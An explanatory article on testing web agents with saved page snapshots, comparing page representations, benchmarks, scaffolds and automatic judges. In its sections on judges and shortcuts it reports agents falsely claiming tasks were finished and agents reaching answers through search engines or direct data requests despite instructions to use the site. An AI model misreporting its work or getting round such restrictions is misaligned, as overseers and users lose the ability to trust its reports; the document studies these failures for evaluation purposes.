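# Evaluating web agents on frozen page snapshots

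## How a web agent sees a page and acts on it

A web agent is a language model, together with the code around it, that carries out everyday tasks on websites, such as renting a truck, finding a flight or looking up a medicine. It does this by repeatedly observing a page and acting on it. The code around the model, called the scaffold, stores the prompts and the memory of earlier steps, prepares each page for the model, retries after failures and executes the model's actions in a browser.

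Researchers usually test web agents by setting a task and checking whether the agent finished it. Snapshot evaluation is narrower. The tester saves individual web pages at one moment, marks the elements on each page that would move the task forward, and asks a model to identify them, one page at a time. Saved pages don't respond to actions, so each test covers only one of the many decisions in a task.

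### One turn of the cycle

*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025), a paper on shortening web pages for language models, gives an example from the medicines site drugs.com. The task is to check the interaction between Novolin N and Novolin R, two forms of insulin.

The scaffold captures the page open in the agent's browser, converts it into a form the model can read, and sends it to the model with the task and a list of the actions so far. The model replies with an action, such as typing "Novolin N" into the box for drug names. The scaffold locates that box in the browser and types the text. The page changes, perhaps by opening a list of matching drugs, and the scaffold captures it again. The agent has to enter a second drug the same way before the site can report on the pair, so even this small task takes several turns.

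Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write the cycle as a policy, a rule that maps what the agent knows to what it does next:

*aₜ = π(sₜ, T, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})*

Here *T* is the task, *sₜ* is the page as the agent observes it at step *t*, and the braces hold the earlier actions. Each action is a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*) of an element, an operation and a value. For example, typing the first drug name is written as (drug-name box, Type, "Novolin N"), while a click needs no value. The website responds to the action with the next page, *sₜ₊₁*, and the cycle repeats.

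The formula simplifies in a few ways. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent sees only part of the computer's state, since a screenshot does not show everything that is running. The survey also treats the policy as typically random, so an agent can take different actions on the same page in different runs. Finally, the formula includes the earlier actions but not the earlier pages. The current page often shows the effects of earlier actions, which makes up for some of what is lost. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the log of past actions omitted a click on a "No" button because the button had no text. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of 2023, identified the click from the screenshot, where the button appeared as selected.

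### Forms in which a model receives a page

Web pages arrive as HTML, a text format in which tags mark out headings, boxes, buttons and links. A much reduced drug checker, invented for illustration, might look like this:

```html
<h1>Interaction checker</h1>
<input id="drug" type="text" placeholder="Drug name">
<button id="add">Add</button>
```

The browser reads the page's HTML and builds a tree of elements in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Scripts on the page can alter this tree, so the DOM at the moment of capture may differ from the HTML the server sent. Writing the DOM back out as HTML records the page's current state as text.

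A CSS selector is a short expression that picks elements out of the tree. `#add` picks the element whose id is "add", while `button` picks every button on the page. Real pages often need longer selectors. Schiepanski and Piël's annotation for one link at the foot of the British government's website, for example, has to specify the fifteenth item of a list and then the link inside it.

HTML from real sites is bulky. Zheng and colleagues describe a page with 423 elements whose HTML would take 186,490 tokens, the word fragments into which a language model's text input is split. A screenshot of the same page took 1,445 tokens. HTML also leaves out anything a page conveys only through images. When a page embeds a document from another site, browser security rules keep that document out of the DOM record, but it still appears in a screenshot.

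A model that works from a plain screenshot has to output pixel coordinates, but model providers shrink images before processing them, which blurs the detail needed for accurate coordinates. With a marked screenshot, the model can output an element's number instead. The scaffold draws numbered boxes around the usable elements and normally adds a text list of them. This technique is known as Set-of-Mark, and Schiepanski and Piël call the result a grounded GUI snapshot. For the checker above, the list would have two lines, `[0] INPUT "Drug name"` and `[1] BUTTON "Add"`.

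The accessibility tree is another text form of the page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the subset of the DOM that matters for displaying the page's content, with each element reduced to its role, its text and a few properties. WebArena puts an ID in front of every element, so `click [1582]` presses the "Add to Cart" button with that ID. The agent therefore chooses from a finite list of elements, and the scaffold doesn't have to work out which one it meant.

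| What the model receives | How it would point to the "Add" button |
|---|---|
| HTML | a CSS selector, `#add` |
| Accessibility tree | the element's ID, such as `[7]` |
| Plain screenshot | coordinates, such as (412, 230) |
| Marked screenshot with its list | the box number, `1` |

Researchers disagree about which form is best. Sager and colleagues favour images because designers follow visual conventions more consistently than coding conventions, so what an agent learns from one site's HTML may not work on another. Schiepanski and Piël argue for HTML, provided it is shortened first. Among the 87 computer-using agents in the survey, 35 relied on text alone, though images had become the most common input by 2024.

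### Planning and grounding

On a single page, an agent can fail at planning, which is deciding what to do next, or at grounding, which is identifying the right element for that action. In Sager and colleagues' example, the plan is "click submit button", and grounding converts it into a click at the button's screen coordinates.

Zheng and colleagues show a case in which a model planned the right action but picked the wrong label. They gave GPT-4V a screenshot with numbered boxes, and it correctly described the element that the task called for. But when asked for that element's number, it gave 10, the label of a neighbouring element, instead of 11. A scaffold would therefore have clicked the wrong element.

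The problem persists with text. On another page in the same study, three "Schedule" buttons had identical HTML. The model received the candidate elements as a list of text choices, which gave it no way to tell the buttons apart. In such cases, the model tended to choose the first one.

The opposite failure on the drug task would be a bad plan with correct grounding. For example, a model might decide to open the site's news section, which doesn't help with the task, and return the right selector for the news link. An observer who sees only the click cannot always tell the two failures apart, because a click on the wrong link may come from a bad decision or from a good decision with the wrong label attached.

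### Three places to test an agent

The most direct way to test an agent is to run it on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Live testing comes closest to how people use agents, but the web changes between runs. Xue and colleagues had to leave out sites with strong protection against bots, and they say they will replace tasks as sites change. At least two people judged every attempt, with a third to settle disagreements. Agents on live sites can also affect real customers and make real purchases, so in their own live tests, Zheng and colleagues had a person watch each step and ruled out logins and final submissions.

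The second option is to run copies of websites on the tester's own machines. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues built a shop, a discussion forum, a software development platform and a content management system, filled them with data from real counterparts, and wrote scripts that reset them to the same starting state. The benchmark has 812 tasks. A program can check the site's database afterwards to see whether, for instance, an order exists, whichever route the agent took. The usual objection is that such benchmarks lack variety. Xue and colleagues note that they contain only a few sites because full replicas of modern sites are so hard to build.

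That objection is now much weaker. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds real sites automatically. One program explores the original and writes a working local version, and a separate one checks the result against the recorded evidence. This produced 244 sites, and for the 84 with cost records the model calls averaged $2.63 per site, a figure that omits some costs. The copies are not yet complete. On five sites that human-assisted developers had also copied, the automatic version looked better in 12 of 14 page states compared blind and tied in the other two, but it passed only 63.3% of the interaction tests, compared with 76.7% for the human-assisted copies.

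Snapshot evaluation uses the third option, saved pages. A saved page is the same for every model on every day, and the agent's mistakes cannot harm a live site. However, the agent cannot explore beyond the states that someone captured, and a click that the recorder never made has no effect. Some systems reduce this problem by recording and replaying network traffic, which lets certain actions produce a response, but Xie and colleagues note that the captured content and the replay software still limit what replay can do.

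The better reason for using saved pages is that, with a single frozen page, a tester can change the model, or the form in which the model receives the page, and keep everything else the same. Another reason is that good self-hosted sites cost too much, but cheap automatic copies weaken that argument.

### Mind2Web and its single recorded path

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is an early large collection of saved pages. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites in 31 domains, mostly English-language sites popular in the United States. A task takes 7.3 actions on average, and an average page has 1,135 elements. Simple filtering before the model sees the page reduced that to 580, but in the training data it also removed the correct element about one time in twenty, which left the model unable to choose it.

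Paid workers from an online labour market proposed the tasks and then demonstrated them in a special browser tool. At each step, the worker selected an element and then chose an operation, which the tool carried out. For actions with consequences, such as posting a comment, workers could choose a fake click that the tool recorded but did not perform. The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations and discarded 61. They saved each page in several formats, including its HTML, its DOM with layout information and the network traffic.

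The result is one reference trajectory per task, the sequence of pages and actions by which one person solved it. A model under test receives the recorded page and the recorded earlier actions, and has to predict the next recorded action. Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page, such as a piece of text inside the right button, but they warn that valid alternative routes can count as failures. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which the recorded worker clicked "More" and then "Natural products database" on the following page. The model clicked "Natural products information" on the first page, which was a more direct way to the goal but did not match the first recorded action.

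Sager and colleagues therefore call task success on such recordings a lower bound on the true rate. That is right if only alternative routes are considered, but the Mind2Web workers closed pop-ups and cleared bot checks before recording, so a model could follow the recorded path perfectly and still get stuck on the live site.

The survey also mixes results from different settings. In arguing for images, it compares success rates below 10% for text-based agents on Mind2Web with up to 38% for an image-based agent built on GPT-4V. The 38% comes from Zheng and colleagues' live tests. On saved pages, with no error allowed, the same agent completed 3.3% of the tasks. It did outperform a text-only GPT-4 agent on live sites, 37.8% to 13.3%, but by less than the survey's comparison implies.

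Recordings also go out of date. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks for their 2025 benchmark, 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recorded path. The saved pages still work because testing doesn't involve the live site, but they test a model on websites as they were in 2023.

### What a snapshot test asks of a model

A snapshot test uses saved pages but doesn't require the model to follow one person's path. Schiepanski and Piël built the D2Snap dataset of 52 such pages from 18 tasks. For each page, the model receives the task and the page in one representation, and must list all the elements that need input for the task to advance. Annotators marked every group of elements that would be a correct answer, and a page may have several.

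The test leaves out much of the full policy. The prompt does not list earlier actions, so the model must infer from the page how far the task has progressed. The answer includes only the element from the triple (*e*, *o*, *v*), although it may name several elements that an ordinary agent would act on one by one. On the three-line drug checker, a correct answer is `#drug` and `#add`. The test does not check their order or what the model would have typed, so a model that confused Novolin N with Novolin R would get the same mark as one that did not. The browser does not carry out any actions, and each page is a separate question, so a wrong answer on one page does not affect the next.

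## Why a whole-task success rate does not show what caused it

The main argument for testing one page at a time is that a whole-task success rate is hard to interpret. When one agent finishes more tasks than another, the cause may be the model, any part of the scaffold, the state of the websites on the day of the test, or the method of deciding what counts as finished.

### What can differ between two agents

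| What may differ | How it can change the success rate |
|---|---|
| Model | It may plan better or identify elements more accurately. |
| System prompt | It may tell the agent to check its work, or to stop too early. |
| Page representation | It may leave out the element that the task needs. |
| Memory | An agent that loses track of earlier steps may repeat them. |
| Retries and step limits | More attempts give more chances to recover from a mistake. |
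| Execution code | A correct choice may never take effect on the page. |
| Site changes | A task may become impossible, or its correct answer may change. |
| Bot blocking | A site may admit one agent's browser and refuse another's. |
| Shortcuts | An agent may find the answer without using the site. |
| Judge | It may accept failures or reject successes. |

Suppose one agent uses an older model that reads marked screenshots, and completes 40 of 100 tasks. Another uses a newer model that reads shortened HTML, and completes 55. The table below gives three cases that would each produce this result, but the tester has seen only the first and last columns. The numbers are invented.

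| | Older model, screenshots | Newer model, screenshots | Older model, HTML | Newer model, HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40 | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| Case B | 40 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Case C | 40 | 30 | 35 | 55 |

In case A the model accounts for the whole improvement, and in case B the representation does. In case C each change lowers the success rate on its own and raises it only when combined with the other, so the 15 extra tasks can't sensibly be divided between them. Testing the two missing combinations would distinguish the cases. But if each of the ten items in the first table had just two versions, there would be 1,024 combinations to test.

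Nearly equal scores are no easier to interpret than different ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists one agent that reached 71.6% on WebArena with Gemini 3 Pro and another that reached 71.2% with GPT-5. The agents also differ in their scaffolds, so the scores don't show that the models are equally good. The survey recommends treating such scores as properties of the whole system.

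Schiepanski and Piël apply this argument to the page representation. They point out that results for complete agents measure it only indirectly, because each agent's own logic also affects the outcome. If an agent that reads HTML beats one that reads screenshots, the reason could be better memory or a more permissive retry rule. They therefore reduce the agent to a model and a prompt, and vary the representation. The prompt still has to change, since it asks for a CSS selector in one case and a box number in another, but this difference is much smaller than the one between two complete agents.

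### Six agents on Online-Mind2Web

The study that introduced the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web shows how much can differ at once between agents in an ordinary comparison. Xue and colleagues tested six agents. Three were open-source: Browser Use, Agent-E and SeeAct, which Zheng and colleagues had released in early 2024. The others were OpenAI's Operator and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, as judged first by people and then by WebJudge, an automatic judge run on two different models.

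| Agent | View of the page | People | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | extended, full page | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | visible part | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | visible part | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | extended, full page | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | visible part | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| Operator | visible part | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |

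Three of the five newer agents did no better than SeeAct, although some developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark.

The agents differed in their test conditions as well as their models, so the results do not show how much of the success of Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 came from the models. Xue and colleagues stopped the open-source agents after 25 steps but allowed Claude Computer Use 3.7 up to 50. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots for a single task, and on the tasks it completed it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. It also ran in OpenAI's remote browser, while Claude used a local copy of Chrome.

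The three open-source agents come closer to a controlled comparison, because they all used the same version of GPT-4o and the same step limit. Their success rates were within three points of each other, even though Browser Use saw less of each page. The view of the page could still matter, because the agents also had different prompts and different code for carrying out actions, and a weakness in either could have cancelled a real advantage of one view.

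Shortcuts explain part of the gap between the earlier reports and these results. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without operating the website. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. A high score on WebVoyager is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use websites. In the main test, the researchers started every agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google.

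### Errors made by the judge

WebVoyager's automatic judge also contributed to the high scores, because it relies partly on the agent's final message, which may be false. In one case, Browser Use listed cars as being for sale near a town in Michigan, but the cars were in Wisconsin and California.

WebJudge decides whether an agent succeeded without using the agent's final message. A language model first lists the requirements stated in the task. It then rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it judges success from the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts 85.7% of the time.

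An agreement rate of about 85% matters more because the errors don't affect all agents equally. In human judgments, Claude Computer Use 3.7 led SeeAct by 25.6 points. WebJudge with o4-mini reduced that lead to 17.3 points, because it scored SeeAct almost exactly right and Claude 9 points too low. That error is as large as many of the differences researchers hope to measure.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors more broadly, comparing the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with labels from six experts on 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. None of the judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures according to the experts. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same data, its precision was 82.0%, but it recognised only 47.8% of the true successes.

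Judges tended to believe what the agent wrote about its work. One agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, but it only put the cereal in the shopping cart. The judge accepted the run and described the cereal as purchased. In another run, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots agreed. A scaffold that makes an agent describe its progress confidently could therefore raise the agent's score without making it better at the task.

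Fixed rules have the opposite weakness. Of the runs accepted by the programs that normally score these benchmarks, 83.8% were successful, but the programs accepted only 55.9% of all successful runs. For example, the program for one WebArena task accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. On the WebArena tasks, GPT-4o had a higher success rate than the open model Qwen2.5-VL when experts judged the runs (42.3% to 33.3%), but a lower one under the rules (25.6% to 29.5%). The runs were identical and only the scoring method changed, though the reversal depends on only a handful of tasks because each model attempted at most 100.

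*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using six mock websites that log every meaningful event, such as adding a product to the basket. A program then checks the log against the events the task requires. The paper also uses this check to measure how often agents wrongly report that they have finished. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna reported success on every task in one scaffold, OpenManus, but had completed only 59% of them. In another scaffold, OpenHands, it reported success on 63.8% and completed 62.5%.

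### The same model in different scaffolds

A direct way to measure the influence of the scaffold is to keep the model fixed and change everything around it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on Online-Mind2Web with SeeAct and Browser Use. These are some of their success rates, in percent:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
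| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 |

Changing the scaffold moved the success rates of GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about ten points each, and it changed which model came out ahead. GPT-5 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points in SeeAct but lost to it by 6.3 points in Browser Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 is an exception in their table. With 300 tasks, a rate near 35% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

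Results from 2026 show the same pattern with newer models. Depending on the scaffold, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed between 57.2% and 82.2% of WebPageBench's 152 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Luna completed between 59.2% and 79.6%. OpenManus was the best scaffold for Gemini and the worst for GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the study by Emelyanov and colleagues, OpenManus controlled the browser through Browser Use but used its own prompts. Compared with plain Browser Use, it raised Gemini's success rate by 11 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 11 points. This suggests that changing the prompts alone can help one model as much as it harms another. The evidence is limited, since each combination of model and scaffold had only one run, and 87 of the 152 tasks are variants of 25 others with a different date picker, colour theme or similar change.

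Scaffolds seem to matter less for success in programming. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. One likely reason is that programming agents read and write text through similar commands, whereas a web scaffold determines what the model sees of a page and how its clicks reach it. Scaffolds can also make a large difference for general assistants. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test by Starace on GAIA, a set of questions for such assistants, in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

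Two agents can also have similar success rates but succeed on different cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares tool-using agents on 570 cases, with three runs per case. Two scaffolds for the same Qwen model had different outcomes on 134 cases, with 75 succeeding only in one scaffold and 59 only in the other. Some of these differences are probably random variation between runs, but the difference of 16 in total successes gives little idea of how differently the two agents behaved.

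Scaffold comparisons show that the code around the model matters, but not which part. SeeAct and Browser Use differ in their prompts, page representations and how they carry out actions. Even the model may not stay fixed, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name.

### Correct decisions that never reach the page

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes in detail what can go wrong between a model and a website. Han submitted four versions of an agent, all using Claude Opus 4.6, to a competition on live websites. Over five days, changes to the scaffold alone raised the score from 31 to 57 out of 100.

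Han divides each step into four stages:

- **Parsing** turns the model's reply into an action. The model sometimes added a stray formatting marker to its reply, and the scaffold typed it into the website's search box. This affected 4.9% of local runs.
- **Execution** carries out the action. In one task the model clicked the same dropdown menu nine times, because the browser drew the list of options outside the page, where the screenshot could not show it.
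- **Feedback** tells the model what happened. After a successful click inside an embedded document, the scaffold reported that nothing had changed, and the model gave up on an action that had worked.
- **Observation** shows the model the next view of the page. Some charts display their values only when the mouse pointer is over them, so an agent that cannot hover never sees the answer.

The most damaging error was in execution. Han noticed that none of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run had landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. The model's provider was shrinking each screenshot from 1920 × 1080 pixels to about 1440 × 810. The model gave coordinates for the smaller image, but the scaffold used them on the full-size page, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner. After Han corrected the scale, the agent clicked within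 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels.

The model in this agent had pointed at the right place, but a scaling error made the failure look like poor grounding. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) looks for such hidden causes by scoring each stage of SeeAct separately. A snapshot test can have the same scaling error, since it also has to match the model's coordinates to a page.

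The coordinate fix did not contribute to the rise from 31 to 57, because it was already in the first submission. Each later submission combined several changes and had only one official run, so the scores alone don't show how much each change contributed. The first ten points came mostly from speed. The first version had attempted only 79 of the 100 tasks when time ran out, and the second finished 97. Han estimates that about seven of the ten points came from finishing more tasks and about three from answering more accurately.

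Han also found that an early version, which could open any web address, got 58% of its correct answers through shortcuts, either by using search engines or by sending requests directly to a site's data service. Telling an agent to avoid such shortcuts may not be enough, so Han removed its ability to open any address it chose.

### Changing one part of a live agent

Researchers can, however, run a complete agent twice and change only one part. This test, called an ablation, avoids the problem of several simultaneous changes and still measures whether the agent finishes the task, which is what users care about.

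Han expected that an agent stuck in a loop would change course if the scaffold sent it a message that its last action had had no effect. In an ablation on ten tasks where the agent kept looping, these messages made no difference. The agent still solved none of the tasks and used the same 400 steps in total. The model acknowledged the messages in its reasoning and then repeated the action. A test on frozen pages could not have produced this result, because it depends on what the agent does after a failed action.

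Changing one part of a web agent also changes the pages it sees later. Suppose a researcher replaces screenshots with HTML, and the agent now opens a category menu instead of using the search box. From then on, the two versions face different pages, some easier than others. The difference in their success rates fairly measures the change's total effect on that agent. It does not show whether HTML makes the right element easier to find, because the two versions no longer choose from the same elements.

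The total effect also depends on the rest of the scaffold. Han first raised the step limit from 40 to 65 and saw no improvement, but that test used an outdated version of the code. With the current code, raising the limit from 40 to 80 increased the number of solved tasks to four out of eight, from at most one.

Cost limits how many such tests are practical. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of more than $450 for each evaluation on Online-Mind2Web, and they left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. At the average price, comparing four page representations with three runs each would cost about $5,400. Han paid $170 to $230 for 100 tasks and therefore tested most changes on between 1 and 24 tasks, which can suggest whether a change helps or hurts but can't establish much else. In a small sample, one task can noticeably change the success rate. *AgentBay* (2025)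 reports success rates of 35.7% and 42.9% for the same agent and model on two machines, but there were only 14 tasks, so the difference was a single task.

Live websites introduce unintended changes. Of the 100 public tasks Han used for development, 16 were on sites Han's network could not reach, and 13 had reference answers that no longer matched the site or defined the quantity differently. The problem grows over time, as the many outdated Mind2Web tasks show. Running both versions of an agent at the same time reduces the effect of site changes, but a site may still block one run and not the other.

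Local copies of websites solve the problems of drift and blocking. WebPageBench can also replace a single control, such as a pop-up calendar, with a plain date field while keeping the task and scoring rules the same. Its published results do not yet separate these variants. But the agent still moves from page to page, so an early difference leads to different pages later.

Freezing each page removes that dependence, but it leaves out much of what Han had to repair, such as clicks that had no effect and false reports about clicks that had worked.

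## Choosing tasks and freezing pages

Building a snapshot dataset starts with choosing tasks, because a page has no right or wrong targets until someone decides what the user wants. The D2Snap dataset is small enough for a reader to follow its construction from the choice of tasks to the finished pages.

### From 300 tasks to 52 pages

Schiepanski and Piël took their tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark of 300 tasks. Its builders classed tasks that take a person up to 5 steps as easy, 6 to 10 as medium, and 11 or more as hard. Schiepanski and Piël drew six tasks at random from each level to reduce selection bias. Hard tasks therefore make up a third of their sample, compared with a quarter of Online-Mind2Web.

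Online-Mind2Web provides tasks and starting addresses but no saved pages, so someone had to work through each task on the live site. One person, who was not an author of the paper, solved all 18 tasks under supervision while the researchers saved the pages. A judge model then checked that all 18 recordings ended in success. Such judges make mistakes, but the check matters less than it would for an agent's run because a supervised person probably failed few of these tasks.

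The dataset contains 52 pairs of a task and a page, or about three per task. In the revised paper, Schiepanski and Piël say they captured the page before every input, but 52 is too few for one page per step, since the six medium and six hard tasks alone need at least 102 steps. In the 2025 version, they say they saved each "notably different" interface, which suggests that several inputs on the same page share one snapshot. If a person renting a truck enters a pick-up place, a date and a time on one form, the dataset would contain that form once, and the agent would be asked for all three fields together.

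Schiepanski and Piël treat each pair as a separate sub-task. They give the model the wording of the whole task, even on the last page, and warn it in the prompt that the page may allow only part of the task. Tasks that pass through more pages contribute more pairs, so a plain average over the 52 pairs gives them more weight than an average over the 18 tasks would.

### Three records of every page

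For every page, the researchers saved a screenshot, a marked screenshot with its text list, and the DOM written out as HTML. A fair comparison of representations needs all three from the same moment. If the screenshot came from Monday and the HTML from Tuesday, a product might have sold out in between, and a difference in scores could come from the change in the page instead of the representation. Saving all three also let an annotator mark the same element as a rectangle of pixels, a box number and a CSS selector.

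A missing form of the page is hard to produce later. A plain screenshot doesn't contain the names or boundaries of elements. HTML alone doesn't determine where elements appear, because the layout also depends on style sheets, fonts, images and the size of the window. The script from the agent Browser Use that makes the marked screenshot has to run in the open page.

The script changes the page while marking it, so a builder should save the plain screenshot and the HTML first. The three records are still taken a moment apart, and a rotating banner may change between them.

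### Choices at the moment of capture

The D2Snap screenshots cover the full page. On the British government's website, one correct link is 4,222 pixels down, on the sixth screenful of a window 720 pixels high. A screenshot of only the visible window would leave out that link, but a model reading the HTML could still find it.

Full-page capture therefore gives the two models roughly the same choice of elements, but a tall page loses more detail when the model's provider shrinks the image. Some sites also load the lower part of a page only when the user scrolls, so the builder has to scroll to the bottom before saving.

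*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from archived websites, shows the model a 1280 × 720 pixel window and lets it scroll, which is closer to ordinary browsing. On frozen pages, though, this setup would require a separate capture for every scroll position, and "scroll down" would have to count as a correct answer.

Saving the DOM is better than saving the HTML that the server first sent, and Schiepanski and Piël save the DOM. Many sites send a nearly empty page and fill it in with scripts, so the original file may contain none of the buttons that the user sees.

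Saving the DOM can still lose information, because a browser that writes it out as HTML normally records a text box's initial value, not what the user has typed since. On the drug-interaction site, the screenshot might show "Novolin N" in a box that is empty in the HTML. If the prompt leaves out earlier actions, a model reading the HTML would reasonably propose to fill the box again. Builders can avoid this by copying the current values into the HTML before they save it.

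When capturing a page for a dataset, it is safer to let it settle and then save every form of the page at once, because an early DOM may lack content that appears in a later screenshot. The DOM is ready before the browser has finished loading images, and Schiepanski and Piël count this as an advantage for a working agent.

A cookie notice or newsletter pop-up may have appeared by the time the builder saves the page. If the builder closes it first, the saved page is easier than the one an agent would encounter, but if it stays open, closing it may be the agent's only correct next step.

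Tasks that mention "next Friday" or "tomorrow" also need a fixed date. The D2Snap prompt includes an instruction to assume that today is July 16, 2025. Without it, a model might use a different date and choose the wrong day in a saved calendar.

Live benchmarks have the opposite problem, because the websites change while the tasks stay the same. For its live tests, *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on general-purpose web agents, moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. This kept the month and day but changed the weekday. For example, 25 December was a Monday in 2023 and is a Friday in 2026.

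A frozen page needs no such edits, but a single date for the whole dataset is exact only for pages captured that day, so it is better to store the capture date with each page. Han similarly recommends keeping a timestamped screenshot with every reference answer in live benchmarks.

### What Mind2Web saved

Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of recorded tasks, has a much fuller record of each page:

| Record | Contents | Possible use |
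|---|---|---|
| MHTML file | The page's HTML and resources in one file | Opening the page again in a browser |
| DOM snapshot | The tree of elements, with layout and style | Finding where each element appeared |
| Screenshot | The page as the worker saw it | Testing models that read images |
| HAR file | All network traffic | Replaying some interactions |
| Trace file | The worker's complete interaction | Checking how the recording was made |

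Deng and colleagues built an agent that read only text, but they also saved the visual pages, so Zheng and colleagues could later test an image-reading model on the same material.

D2Snap contains less, in a form ready to send to a model, which makes the test easy to run but harder to extend. For example, trying a different way of drawing boxes requires the position of every element, which the HTML doesn't include. Webfuse's *D2Snap* code repository has a command for re-creating the snapshots, but if a site has changed, its new snapshot would need new annotations.

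### What a frozen page loses

Some losses affect only one representation. The HTML leaves out documents embedded from other sites, such as payment forms and maps. It also leaves out the contents of a canvas, an area on which a script draws directly, as some online spreadsheets do. The DOM contains a single element for the whole drawing, so a spreadsheet cell inside it has no selector. Srivastava and colleagues give canvas drawing as one reason their agent uses only screenshots.

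Because of these gaps, a model reading HTML cannot name the only correct target if it is inside an embedded payment form. The builder must then decide whether to keep the page. If it stays, HTML fails automatically, which is fair if the test is meant to measure how well HTML works across the whole web. Removing it makes the test fairer to the model, but the remaining pages then favour HTML.

Closed menus cause the opposite problem. Their links are often already in the DOM while still hidden from view. On the British government page, the annotators accepted a link in the closed menu at the top. That answer has a CSS selector but no pixel position or box number, so only a model reading HTML can give it. The model then gets credit for a link that an agent on the live site could not click without first opening the menu.

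Many menus open when the mouse pointer moves over them, and static datasets handle this poorly. Mind2Web's workers could record a hover, but Deng and colleagues converted hovers to clicks in the final data. The D2Snap prompt instructs the model to assume that only pointing and clicking are possible. Neither dataset can therefore show whether a model would hover when it needs to.

A snapshot also lacks anything that needs a reply from the server. The saved drug checker, for example, cannot list matching drugs. The builder can capture that list as another page, but only for the text the recorder typed. The same limitation applies to prices that change with the date and error messages about a badly filled form.

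A web archive recovers part of this behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues save a site's code, images and server responses, then replay them in a browser so that an agent can open menus and choose dates. Their test set has 200 short tasks, such as setting a start date or moving a slider, on archived real sites. The best model in their 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 64.8% of the tasks. On a frozen page, a model would often get full credit for naming the date field, though setting the date may be harder.

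Replay shows an error if the agent does something that the recorder did not and the saved scripts cannot handle it alone. Sites that block robots are often impossible to archive. Some web addresses contain a timestamp or a session number, so a request made during replay may not match the recorded one unless the software corrects for the difference.

### Pages from one successful path

The D2Snap pages come from attempts that succeeded, so they leave out many situations that agents face. An agent may open the wrong product, search for a misspelt name and get no results, or reach a page that requires a login. A recording of a person who solves the task efficiently includes few such pages.

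Mind2Web's demonstrations are even cleaner. Workers explored the site and practised the task unrecorded, then returned to the homepage, reset anything they had changed, and began the demonstration. Afterwards, Deng and colleagues removed unnecessary steps from 187 of the 2,350 tasks. These choices make the correct next action clearer, but the dataset therefore contains rehearsed routes instead of first attempts.

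An agent probably does much of its work on the missing pages. Even on the Online-Mind2Web tasks that it completed, Operator took far more steps than a person. Some of the extra steps were small actions on the same pages, but others must have led to states that an efficient recording would not include. Two models could score equally well on the recorded pages but differ widely in how they recover from a mistake.

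The selection also makes the test easier, because every page in the dataset contains an element that advances the task. Models never have to recognize that they are on the wrong page, and a model that always picks the most promising element is not penalized.

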